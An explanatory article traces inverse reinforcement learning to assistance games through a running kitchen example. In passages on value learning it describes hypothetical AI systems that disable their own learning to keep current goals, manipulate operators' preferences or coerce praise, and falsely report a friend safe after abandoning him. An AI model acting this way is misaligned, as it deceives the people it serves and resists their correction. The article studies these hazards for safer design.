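# Observing a person's reward and serving it: from inverse reinforcement learning to assistance games

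## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In IRL, the behaviour is observed and the reward function has to be inferred. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Control engineers had an older version, inverse optimal control, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces back to Kalman's work of 1964.

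Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people can often show a task that they could not specify. A robot can learn from a demonstration by copying the movements (behavioural cloning) or by inferring the objective behind them. Copied movements tend to fail if, for example, a mug is on a different shelf, whereas a robot that has the objective can make a new plan. Ramachandran and Amir make this case in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and they also list uses outside robotics, such as modelling how animals learn, or a poker program that infers how much an opponent values money and certain hands.

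IRL also suggests that a machine could help a person by watching her, inferring her reward function and acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two gaps in this approach and proposes a two-player game in its place. Both gaps arise from the way IRL sets up the problem.

### A kitchen as a decision problem

A robot watches a woman come into her kitchen in the morning. The usual mathematical description of her situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next.

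A very small kitchen will do. Her mug is empty, full of coffee or full of tea, and those are the three states. With an empty mug she can brew coffee, steep tea or wait. A full cup lasts one step, whatever she does, and then the mug is empty again. (In a less tidy kitchen the coffee machine would jam now and then, and the transitions would be probabilities.)

Her reward function $R$ gives a number to each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes later reward count for less. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the value of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

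$$V^\pi(s_1) = E\left[R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3) + \dots \mid \pi\right]$$

Planning means finding the policy with the highest value, given the reward function and the transitions. If coffee is worth 1 to her and the other two states are worth 0, then starting from an empty mug, brewing at every chance earns $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots$, or about 4.74. Steeping tea at every chance earns nothing, so she brews.

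IRL treats $R$ as unknown and keeps the rest of the problem the same. Ng and Russell describe the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Ramachandran and Amir report that Russell's 1998 version gives the learner three things: measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The robot in the corner has a model of the kitchen and has watched her brew coffee every time the mug was empty, and it has to infer $R$ from these.

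### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a known policy optimal in a known environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a policy $\pi$ is optimal for $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

$R$ is now a list with one reward per state. $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states when she follows $\pi$, $P_a$ is the same table for taking action $a$ in every state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the list of state values under her policy. So the inequality requires that, in every state, her own action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as the one $a$ would lead to.

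In the kitchen example, the algebra requires only that coffee be worth at least as much as tea and at least as much as an empty mug. Any reward function $R$ that meets both conditions fits. Written in the order (empty, coffee, tea), examples include (0, 1, 0), (5, 7, 5), (0, 1, 0.9), (0, 1, −50) and (0, 0, 0).

Amin and Singh identify three causes of this ambiguity. The first is that a constant reward, such as (0, 0, 0), makes every policy optimal. The second is that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same amount to every state, which is how (0, 1, 0) becomes (5, 7, 5), never changes a choice in any environment. They regard both as superficial, a matter of how the reward is written down. The third, which does have consequences, is that the observed behaviour may be too limited to distinguish rewards that really differ. For example, (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −50) predict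 the same choice every morning until the beans run out, when the first favours tea and the second favours an empty mug.

A learner who can change the environment can learn more about a person's reward by experimenting. It can hide the coffee beans and see whether she makes tea. To find out how much she likes tea, it can offer her a choice between a certain cup of tea and a coffee machine that works half the time. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose any transitions needs only a small number of such experiments (logarithmic, in their analysis) to identify the reward as precisely as possible, which is up to units and offset, excluding the constant reward. In the related setting of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each task adds a known reward to the person's unknown one, which fixes the units and leaves only the offset undetermined.

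The robot in the corner has no such freedom. It sees only one kitchen, so its designers need another way to choose among the rewards that explain her behavior equally well. Ng and Russell's heuristic picks the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms other policies. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a simple rule of this kind sets coffee to 1, the empty mug to −1 and tea somewhere below zero. The values for tea and the empty mug come from the rule, since nobody has ever watched her choose between tea and nothing. Recent work still needs such rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which doesn't require any demonstrator to be optimal, faces the same ambiguity and selects the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

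How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner who only wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. All the candidates except the constant one meet this condition in the kitchen with beans, but not in the kitchen without beans.

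### Expert demonstrators, noisy ones, and a Bayesian update

Everything so far depends on an assumption about how the woman's behaviour relates to her reward. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without some assumption of this kind. In the inequality above, the assumption is that her behaviour collects as much reward as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert, meaning that she pursues her own immediate reward as well as anyone could and acts as if no robot were there.

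Taken strictly, this is brittle. Let her make tea on one distracted morning, and every reward that puts coffee above tea is out. So Ramachandran and Amir, in 2007, replaced the strict rule with a probability:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, if $R$ is the true reward. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so the demonstrator usually takes the best action, sometimes a slightly worse one, and rarely a terrible one. The number $\alpha$ measures how reliably she chooses well. This demonstrator is called "noisily expert", or Boltzmann-rational after the distribution in physics. She makes mistakes, but she still isn't choosing her actions to inform an observer.

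Given the probability of each action under each candidate reward, Bayes' theorem updates the probability of each reward from the observed actions. For example, the candidate rewards "coffee only", (0, 1, 0), and "either drink", (0, 1, 1), both fit the observed coffee-making under the strict rule. With $\alpha = 2$, the numbers for an empty mug are as follows.

| Action | Value if coffee only | Probability | Value if either drink | Probability |
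|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brew coffee | 4.74 | 0.64 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| Steep tea | 3.84 | 0.11 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| Wait | 4.26 | 0.25 | 4.26 | 0.16 |

(Waiting beats tea for someone who only cares about coffee, since the tea ties up the mug for a step.)

Let the robot begin with even odds. She brews coffee. The probability of "coffee only" becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.42} \approx 0.61$$

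After she makes three cups of coffee, the probability that she wants only coffee is 0.78. Then she makes one cup of tea, and it falls to 0.48, slightly below where it started. The tea is stronger evidence than the three coffees because someone who wants only coffee seldom makes tea, while someone who likes both drinks often makes coffee.

The answer depends on $\alpha$, whose value here is made up. At $\alpha = 0$ all three actions are equally likely under both rewards, so the robot learns nothing however many mornings it watches. At $\alpha = 20$ a single cup of tea almost rules out "coffee only". If the robot misjudges how carefully she chooses, it will be too confident or not confident enough about her reward.

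Nor does noise make the reward unique, though it helps, since a noisy chooser gives away how much better one option is than another and not merely which is best. The theory here mostly concerns a close cousin of the noisy expert, an agent who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied (entropy regularisation). For such an agent *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set of rewards behind a policy $\pi$ in closed form:

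$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\, E\left[\nu_{t+1}(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\nu$ is any function one likes, so long as it is zero at the final step. The $\nu$ terms credit her with some amount in each state and charge the discounted amount for the next state in advance. Added up along a path, everything cancels except the credit for the starting state, which no choice of hers can change. This freedom goes by the name of potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a fixed environment and starting distribution, that what remains undetermined is exactly potential shaping plus whatever the reward does in situations the behaviour never reaches. The way out is again variety. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations under two different discount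 factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

### Hidden states, other players and lost reward

So far, the woman has seen everything that matters in her kitchen. Now suppose the beans are in an opaque tin and she does not know whether any are left. Her problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent plans while part of the state is hidden. She has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the hidden part might be, and looking into the tin can be worth a step even though it produces no coffee. If she wrongly thinks the tin is empty and makes tea, a robot that knows about the beans will infer a taste for tea. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) deals with this by assuming only that agents act optimally according to their own model of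 the task, which may be mistaken. The robot also faces a hidden state, which is her reward function. If a few unknown quantities, the reward parameters $\theta$, determine that function, then the 0.61 above is a belief about $\theta$.

A best response is the policy that does best when the other player's policy is fixed. Two policies can be best responses to each other even when another pair would be better for both players. If a person always reaches for a mug in the left cupboard, the robot's best response is to put clean mugs there, and if the robot always puts them there, the person's best response is to reach left. But the right cupboard might be closer to the coffee machine, in which case both would be better off using it.

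Regret is the reward lost relative to a stated ideal, such as acting with full knowledge of $\theta$. Ramachandran and Amir call the same idea policy loss, the value of the optimal policy under the true reward minus the value of the policy followed. Making tea at every chance has a regret of 4.74 if the person has the "coffee only" reward and zero if she has the "either drink" reward. Regret can stay at zero for a long time and then jump. A plan based on the reward (0, 1, 0.9) when her true reward is (0, 1, −50) has no regret while there are coffee beans. Once they run out, the plan switches to tea and the regret is about 237.

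Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a learner that is unsure of the reward minimises its expected loss by planning for the probability-weighted average of the candidates. After one cup of coffee, that average is (0, 1, 0.39), and the learner plans to brew.

### Two questions outside the definition

An IRL algorithm finishes when it returns a reward function, or a probability distribution over several. Suppose a robot has watched a person drink three cups of coffee and assigns a probability of 0.78 to her reward function being "coffee only". The definition of IRL doesn't specify what the robot should do with that estimate. Planning for the average reward minimises loss, but the robot still needs to know who bears the loss and whose drinking determines it. The robot might adopt her reward function as its own, and so come to like coffee itself, or it might treat the function as a fact about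 her.

The other question is whether the woman is acting with the robot in mind. She can see it, and she may know that it is learning from her. One morning she might open the cupboard where she keeps the spare beans, though she doesn't need them that day, and hold the door open a moment longer than she has to. A robot that assumes expert demonstration, whether strict or noisy, has to attribute this to error or to some small reward for standing at an open cupboard, because neither assumption lets it consider that she might be acting with the robot in mind.

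## Adopting the demonstrator's reward, and the coffee objection

The simplest thing a robot can do with an inferred reward function is maximise it, and early work on IRL mostly aimed at this. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* names two uses for the method, learning a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system optimises. It does not list helping the person being observed. A current robotics text, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still presents IRL as a kind of imitation learning, alongside behavioural cloning, and for many tasks that is the right way to use it.

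### Taking the demonstrator's place

A highway driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how much weight each of these things should get. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust such rewards by hand until the behaviour looks right. A teenager learns to drive by watching a parent, not by being given a list of weights. Traffic is different on every trip, so the teenager can't repeat the parent's exact path but can reuse the way the parent trades these things off.

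Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that record, for example, whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \mid \pi\right]$$

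where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature under $\pi$. Two drivers with the same totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Close is nearly as good: if the distance between the two lists is at most $\epsilon$, and the weights form a vector of length at most 1, the two values differ by at most $\epsilon$.

So the robot only has to match the expert's totals, and it does this in rounds. It begins with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is at most $\epsilon$. The designer can then try out the policies and choose one, or the robot can pick one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel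 and Ng prove that the number of rounds and the sufficient number of demonstrations both grow only slightly faster than the number of features.

The weights from the final round may be quite unlike the expert's, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge. Their guarantee concerns how well the robot performs by the expert's unknown reward, and the robot can perform well without finding that reward. The ambiguity described above is therefore much less troubling as long as the robot will be driving on the same roads.

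Another argument for learning rewards is that they transfer, as with the mug that had moved to a different shelf. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) add that if the robot meets states the expert never visited, its designer may only need to extend the reward function to cover them. In their best-known example, researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used that reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres by ordinary reinforcement learning.

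The two arguments don't quite combine. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee holds in the environment where the robot observed the expert. Weights that merely reproduced the expert's behaviour there may be wrong in a new environment, just as a reward that fitted every morning with coffee beans could fail on the first morning without them. A robot that has to work in a new environment does need something close to the true reward.

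Learning a reward function also has an engineering advantage. Once a robot has one, finding a policy is a standard problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so designers can improve the planner without collecting new demonstrations, or improve the reward estimate without changing the planner. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) divides the work further and has the robot learn the features separately from the weights that combine them. The separation between reward learning and planning is less clean inside the algorithms. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, most IRL methods iterate between two coupled steps. Abbeel and Ng's rounds are an example, since each one includes a complete planning problem.

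All of this works because the robot takes the expert's place. Arora and Doshi state that the learner can use the reward as it is if the learner shares the expert's environment and goals. Self-driving software, for example, takes the driver's place, so "The car I am driving has not hit anything" is as good a goal for the software as for the driver. Software that avoided only collisions involving cars driven by the original demonstrator would be dangerous.

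In other applications of IRL, the learner infers a person's reward without adopting it. Arora and Doshi's running example is a car merging into heavy traffic that infers the preferences of the driver next to it to predict whether she will brake. Others have used IRL to predict the routes of taxis and the movements of pedestrians. In one application, the learner inferred the preferences of guards on a perimeter patrol to get past them. The inference is the same in all these cases, and what the learner does with the result depends entirely on its designers' purpose.

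### Who gets the last cup

A household robot watches a person in order to help her, rather than to replace her or merely predict what she will do. Stuart Russell described this case in 2015, in his answer to the annual question posed by the website Edge. A domestic robot sees its owner making coffee each morning and concludes that coffee is sometimes a good thing. Russell wrote that the robot is learning to play its part in a decision problem with several agents, where the aim is to maximise human values, and is not learning to desire coffee itself.

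A year later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, turned the remark into an objection. They considered the idea that IRL alone could give machines the right objectives if a robot observed human behaviour, learned the human's reward function and behaved according to it. They found two flaws. The first, which they call obvious, is that people's behaviour often shows that they want coffee, especially in the morning, and a robot can learn this through IRL, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!"

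Conn (2016) retold the example for the Future of Life Institute in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, with a robot that discovers how much coffee matters, "not to itself, of course", but to the human, and then makes some without being asked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the flawed robot as learning to drink coffee when it should have learned to make it. That version slightly obscures the point, because a robot that learned to make coffee but kept it for itself would have the same flaw.

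Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the fullest version of the coffee objection in 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan for a podcast on AI risk. In his example, someone gets up, washes her face and goes to get a coffee. A robot that infers her reward function and naively optimises it will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. He said the robot should instead watch the routine and, the next day, make the coffee while she is washing, so that it is ready for her.

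The robot can go wrong in this way even if its inference is faultless. Call the woman in the kitchen Alice, and suppose there is enough coffee for one more cup. Having the coffee is worth 10 and fetching it costs 1. When Alice is alone she can fetch the cup, for a total of 9, or leave it, for 0, and she fetches it. Here are two rewards that explain her choice:

- "Whoever acts has coffee": 10 if the agent choosing the action ends up with the cup, minus 1 for fetching it.
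- "Alice has coffee": 10 if Alice ends up with the cup, minus 1 for fetching it.

Only Alice acts in the demonstrations, so the two rewards assign the same value to everything she could do. A noisy expert would therefore fetch the cup with the same probability under either reward. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the two rewards then stay the same, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

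The next day Alice is washing her face and the robot is in the kitchen with the last of the coffee.

| Robot's action | "Whoever acts has coffee" | "Alice has coffee" | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup and keep it | 9 | −1 | 4 |
| Fetch the cup and bring it to Alice | −1 | 9 | 4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first reward the robot should keep the cup, and under the second it should bring it to Alice. If it acts on the wrong one, the regret is 10. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for a learner uncertain about the reward is to plan for the average reward. If the robot does this and thinks both rewards equally likely, keeping the cup and delivering it have the same expected reward.

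Experiments on the kitchen, such as hiding the beans or breaking the machine, could separate a taste for tea from indifference to it, but they can't separate these two rewards. As long as Alice is the only one acting, "whoever acts" and "Alice" refer to the same person. Adding a guest might help. If he gets up to fetch the last cup and Alice is glad for him to keep it, that supports the reward for "whoever acts", and if she asks him to bring it to her, that supports the reward for "Alice".

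The trouble arises because IRL uses a single-agent decision problem. A model with one agent can have a state called "full of coffee" without specifying whose coffee it is. This matters once a designer moves the reward function into a world with a second agent. A self-referring reward, such as "I have coffee", refers to whichever agent is maximising it, so its meaning changes when the reward moves from Alice to the robot, whereas a person-specific reward, such as "Alice has coffee", keeps its meaning.

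In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng suggest that a driver's "true" reward function is perhaps "personal happiness", which is a self-referring reward. A car that adopted it literally would pursue its own happiness. They don't use this reward because nobody knows how to write happiness as a function of the state of the road. Instead they use features such as lanes and collisions, which a car can safely take over from a driver. The choice of features, rather than the algorithm, protects the passengers here. If the only feature were whether the acting agent has coffee, a robot that matched Alice's total would drink as much coffee as she does and still fully meet the performance guarantee.

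### A run that nobody else can take

An obvious fix is to replace each reference to the actor in the inferred reward with "Alice". This works for coffee, since Alice doesn't mind who fetches the cup. It fails when she values doing the activity herself, because the robot can't do it and then give her the result. Suppose she likes to run before work. A robot that runs in her place does nothing for her, and one that pushes her round the park in a wheelchair takes her the same distance but doesn't give her a run.

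Let her have one free half-hour, in which she can run or wash up. A run of her own is worth 10 to her, and clean dishes are worth 4 no matter who washes them. On her own she runs. With a robot in the house, the rewards to Alice are these:

| | Robot runs | Robot washes up |
|---|---|---|
| Alice runs | 10 | 14 |
| Alice washes up | 4 | 4 |

A robot that learns from her that running beats washing up, and so goes running itself, leaves her with a reward of 10 and a sink full of dishes. It would help her most by washing up, which she chose not to do. To represent this, the reward function needs separate arguments for her action and the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for the reward parameters. The coffee example didn't need separate actions because the state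 could record who had the cup, but the reward for the run depends on what she does, so $a^H$ has to appear in the reward itself.

Imitation can still be the best way to help. If Alice is carrying boxes out to a van, the robot should probably carry boxes too. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that imitation learning is only one type of solution to an assistance game, his general term for a problem where a machine acts on behalf of a person whose goals it must learn.

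### A fixed objective with unknown content

The 2016 remedy is to give the robot a single objective, which is to maximise reward for the human, and never to change it. At first the robot doesn't know what that reward is. As it learns, it gets better at its job, but the job stays the same. In symbols, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{observations}) \, V_\theta(\pi)$$

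where $V_\theta(\pi)$ is how well things go for Alice when the robot follows $\pi$ and her reward parameters are $\theta$. New observations change the probabilities and leave the rest of the formula alone. On the morning when the odds of "coffee only" stood at 0.78, such a robot would have made her coffee, and after the cup of tea brought them down to 0.48 it would have been less sure what to make. At no point would its goal have changed from serving Alice to producing coffee.

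On any single morning, a robot that keeps replacing its goals with its latest estimate of Alice's might do exactly the same things, but the two designs behave differently when the robot can foresee its own learning. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns to rate outcomes from labelled examples and currently rates highly a world full of animatronic dolls that imitate happy people. The system can predict that further training data would lower those ratings and lead it to produce fewer dolls. That would be a worse outcome by its current ratings, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns, if it can.

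*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) treats the problem more generally. An agent that acquires its values during development may have a motive to influence which values it acquires. The paper works out when this happens and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Another way to avoid it is to give the agent a fixed objective. If a robot's objective is to serve Alice, and tomorrow's evidence will show that she has gone off coffee because it keeps her awake, the robot does better by seeing the evidence than by avoiding it.

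This design is older than the 2016 paper. Daniel Dewey proposed a version in 2011, in "Learning What to Value". *value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, summarises his idea as uncertainty over utility functions: the agent considers all possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability, where another designer would have installed just one. (A utility function does the same work here as a reward function, except that it scores a whole history at once.) In *value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the same forum, a participant explains how such an agent would choose. It considers every possible future history $h$ of its own observations and actions, and it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

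$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The first probability is the chance that the history occurs. The second is the weight the agent would give to the utility function $U$ if it did.

The same participant calls this a "mutable value system", which seems fair as a description of what an observer would see, since the agent may pursue tea this week and coffee the next. The formula behind both pursuits is nevertheless constant. Whether the agent has a motive to interfere with its own learning depends on where $P(U \mid h)$ comes from. Suppose that $U$ stands for a fact that was settled before the agent did anything, such as what Alice likes, and that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem. Then, whichever action it considers, the probabilities it expects to hold afterwards average out to the ones it holds now:

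$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, P(U \mid h) = P(U)$$

The agent cannot expect any action to make an easily satisfied utility function more probable. But if the designer has instead made $P(U \mid h)$ depend on whatever the owner said last, the agent can gain by getting the owner to ask for something easy. Soares warns of a similar hazard for systems that model an operator and pursue the modelled preferences. They may come to favour actions that change the operator, because the new preferences would be easier to fulfil.

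Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this in their formal model by making $\theta$ static. It is drawn at random before the first move, and neither player can change it. This is unrealistic because it means Alice's tastes never change.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* illustrates value learning with an example in which someone writes down a set of values and seals the paper in an envelope. According to a chapter summary, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), the machine's final goal is to "maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope". The machine can't know at first what those values are, but it can form hypotheses about them and assign probabilities to each. Like the static $\theta$, the values in the envelope are fixed, so no amount of persuasion will change them.

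*Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares such a machine to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The notes contrast it with an ordinary reinforcement learner, using the example of an owner who repeatedly calls various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might learn to make the owner say the word as often as possible, while a value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden. The value learner would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, because that would only make the word a worse clue.

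One member of the reading group objected that the owner's remark creates a positive training example, so a machine that forces her to say "friendly" fits the training data just as well as one that behaves in a friendly way. Another answered that the remark makes something a training example but doesn't make it friendly, and a machine that models the situation this way has no reason to force her to say the word. Both seem right. As in the case of the last cup of coffee, two readings fit all the data but lead to opposite actions, and the difference comes from what the designer builds in before the learning begins.

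Dewey and Bostrom leave open what the machine should treat as evidence about the unknown values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took their answer from IRL, which uses what people do as the evidence. In the lecture slides *AI*, Russell summarises the combined approach in three ideas: the robot's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human values, it is initially uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

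Descriptions of this proposal can seem to contradict each other about whether the robot is given an objective. The 2016 paper's introduction proposes a robot with a fixed objective, but its conclusion recommends not putting a specific purpose into the machine. In his slides, Russell likewise gives the robot an "only objective" but says, when discussing the off-switch, that it has not been given one. These statements are compatible if the objective is like an instruction to follow what is written in the envelope, where the designers fix the instruction but don't write the contents.

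### How deep the objection goes

The proponents of the coffee objection consider it minor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the flaw "easily fixed". In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell called the change "kind of a minor tweak" and said you wouldn't lose sleep over the issue.

IRL may never have had the flaw at all. In 2015 Soares classed it as a "do what I mean" approach, in which an agent tries to "identify and maximize the reward function of some other agent". If Alice's reward function ranges over states of the whole world, including who is holding which cup, a robot that maximises it will see to it that Alice gets the coffee. The robot can even adopt the function as its own and still serve her, because it will then want Alice to have coffee. Russell's answer to Edge supports this reading. He presents the robot that does not desire coffee as an application of IRL, the method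 he and his co-authors would fault a year later for producing robots that do. The objection therefore fails as a criticism of the definition of IRL, which ends with the reward function and leaves its use open. It does apply to the habit of having a machine adopt the demonstrator's reward, which made good sense for cars and helicopters but which a designer might carry over to a household robot without thinking.

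Still, an IRL algorithm usually returns a reward function on the states and actions of a model with one agent, not on the whole world. Someone has to translate this function for a world with two agents, and observations of Alice alone in the mornings don't show how. In a kitchen the translation is trivial, because the designer types in "Alice". Soares gives reasons to expect it to be harder for a highly capable machine that builds its own model of the world.

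One of them concerns what the reward is defined over. Suppose a man asks such a machine to hide his friend. It can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money it saves on improving the man's life, and report that the friend is safe. If the man trusts the report, what he observes is better in the second case, so a reward defined over his observations would favour the betrayal, even though it has the right person as its beneficiary. The reward has to be defined over what actually happens to the friend.

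Another difficulty is that the machine has to mark off some part of its world model as the operator and apply explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. As the machine's understanding improves, the thing marked "operator" may change from a simple reward function into a shifting collection of cells and atoms, and the marking has to survive the change. Soares regards this as an open problem. "Easily fixed" is accurate for the 2016 model, where $\theta$ belongs to the human by definition and both players receive the same reward. But that model assumes the hard part is already solved, because the machine doesn't have to work out for itself which part of the world is Alice.

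The model also takes the robot's motivation as given. Soares remarks that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction, yet they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, a machine could fully understand Alice's love of coffee and have no motivation to act on it, unless its builders had given it one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set this possibility aside with a comparison to economics. They argue that employees have their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the difference in information, because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. That holds for a robot whose designers can write down its objective and have it pursue exactly that, as the robot in the model does.

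The flaw mattered to Hadfield-Menell mainly because it pointed to a deeper one, which is that IRL assumes Alice doesn't know the robot is watching. If the robot works beside her and not in her place, what it learns affects her own mornings, so she has every reason to think about what it is learning when she reaches for the coffee.

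## Serving a person who is modelled as part of the environment

A designer can accept that Alice may act with the robot in mind and still leave this out of the model. The model then needs only one decision-maker, the robot. Alice has a goal that the robot can't see, and her actions depend on that goal in some regular way, much as the coffee machine's output depends on which button is pressed. The robot has to plan around both Alice and the machine. Researchers were designing assistants this way well before 2016, and some still do.

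### Hidden goals and regular habits

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call the problem a hidden-goal MDP. Fern and colleagues called it an "assistant POMDP" in a 2007 conference version. At the start of each episode, the user picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes she might cook or the folders she might open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not her goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can pass. All rewards count from the user's point of view, so the coffee objection doesn't arise.

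The model also includes the user's policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ when her goal is $g$. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense", but it has to be fixed, meaning that the probabilities for a given state and goal never change. She can still respond to the assistant, because what it does can change the state. If it opens a door, she may walk through. If it asks a question, the question becomes part of the state and her answer is an action. The assistant can use the policy to update the probability of each goal after every action she takes, as the robot did with the cups of coffee and tea.

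Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known. This holds even though the only hidden part of the POMDP is the user's goal, which stays fixed during an episode, and even if the world itself contains no randomness. Their proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and they call these cases pathological.

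With a more cooperative user, a simple rule guarantees good results. Suppose the assistant can only make offers, a wrong offer carries no penalty, and the user accepts any offer that suits her goal. The assistant makes the offer that suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with her behaviour, weighted by their initial probabilities. Every refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, she can refuse at most three offers before the assistant knows what she wants. In general, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start.

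Outside this special case, Fern and colleagues use a heuristic. They work out the value $Q_g(s,a)$ that each assistant action $a$ would have if the goal were known to be $g$, and average over the goals, weighting each by its probability given $O_t$, everything the assistant has observed up to time $t$:

$$H(s,a,O_t) = \sum_g Q_g(s,a)\, P(g \mid O_t)$$

They also need the user's policy, which a new assistant won't have. They start by assuming the user acts like the noisy expert described earlier, then correct this guess as data on the real user come in.

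### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistants in two computer games. In one, the player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood or gold, and must open a door to leave each square. The assistant tries to open the right door before the player does. The better of two versions of the assistant saved 55% of the actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

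In the other game, the player cooks one of eight dishes with ingredients from two cupboards. The assistant could do most of what the player could, but Fern and colleagues did not let it pour ingredients into the bowl, because that can't be undone. One version of the assistant saved 64% of the actions. The other saved 54% and tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the rest. This may be because it scored waiting as if its later help would be perfect, whereas the first version scored each action as if it were the assistant's last.

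The researchers calculated these savings against perfect play without an assistant, not against a control group. They consider the figures pessimistic because real players without help would not play perfectly.

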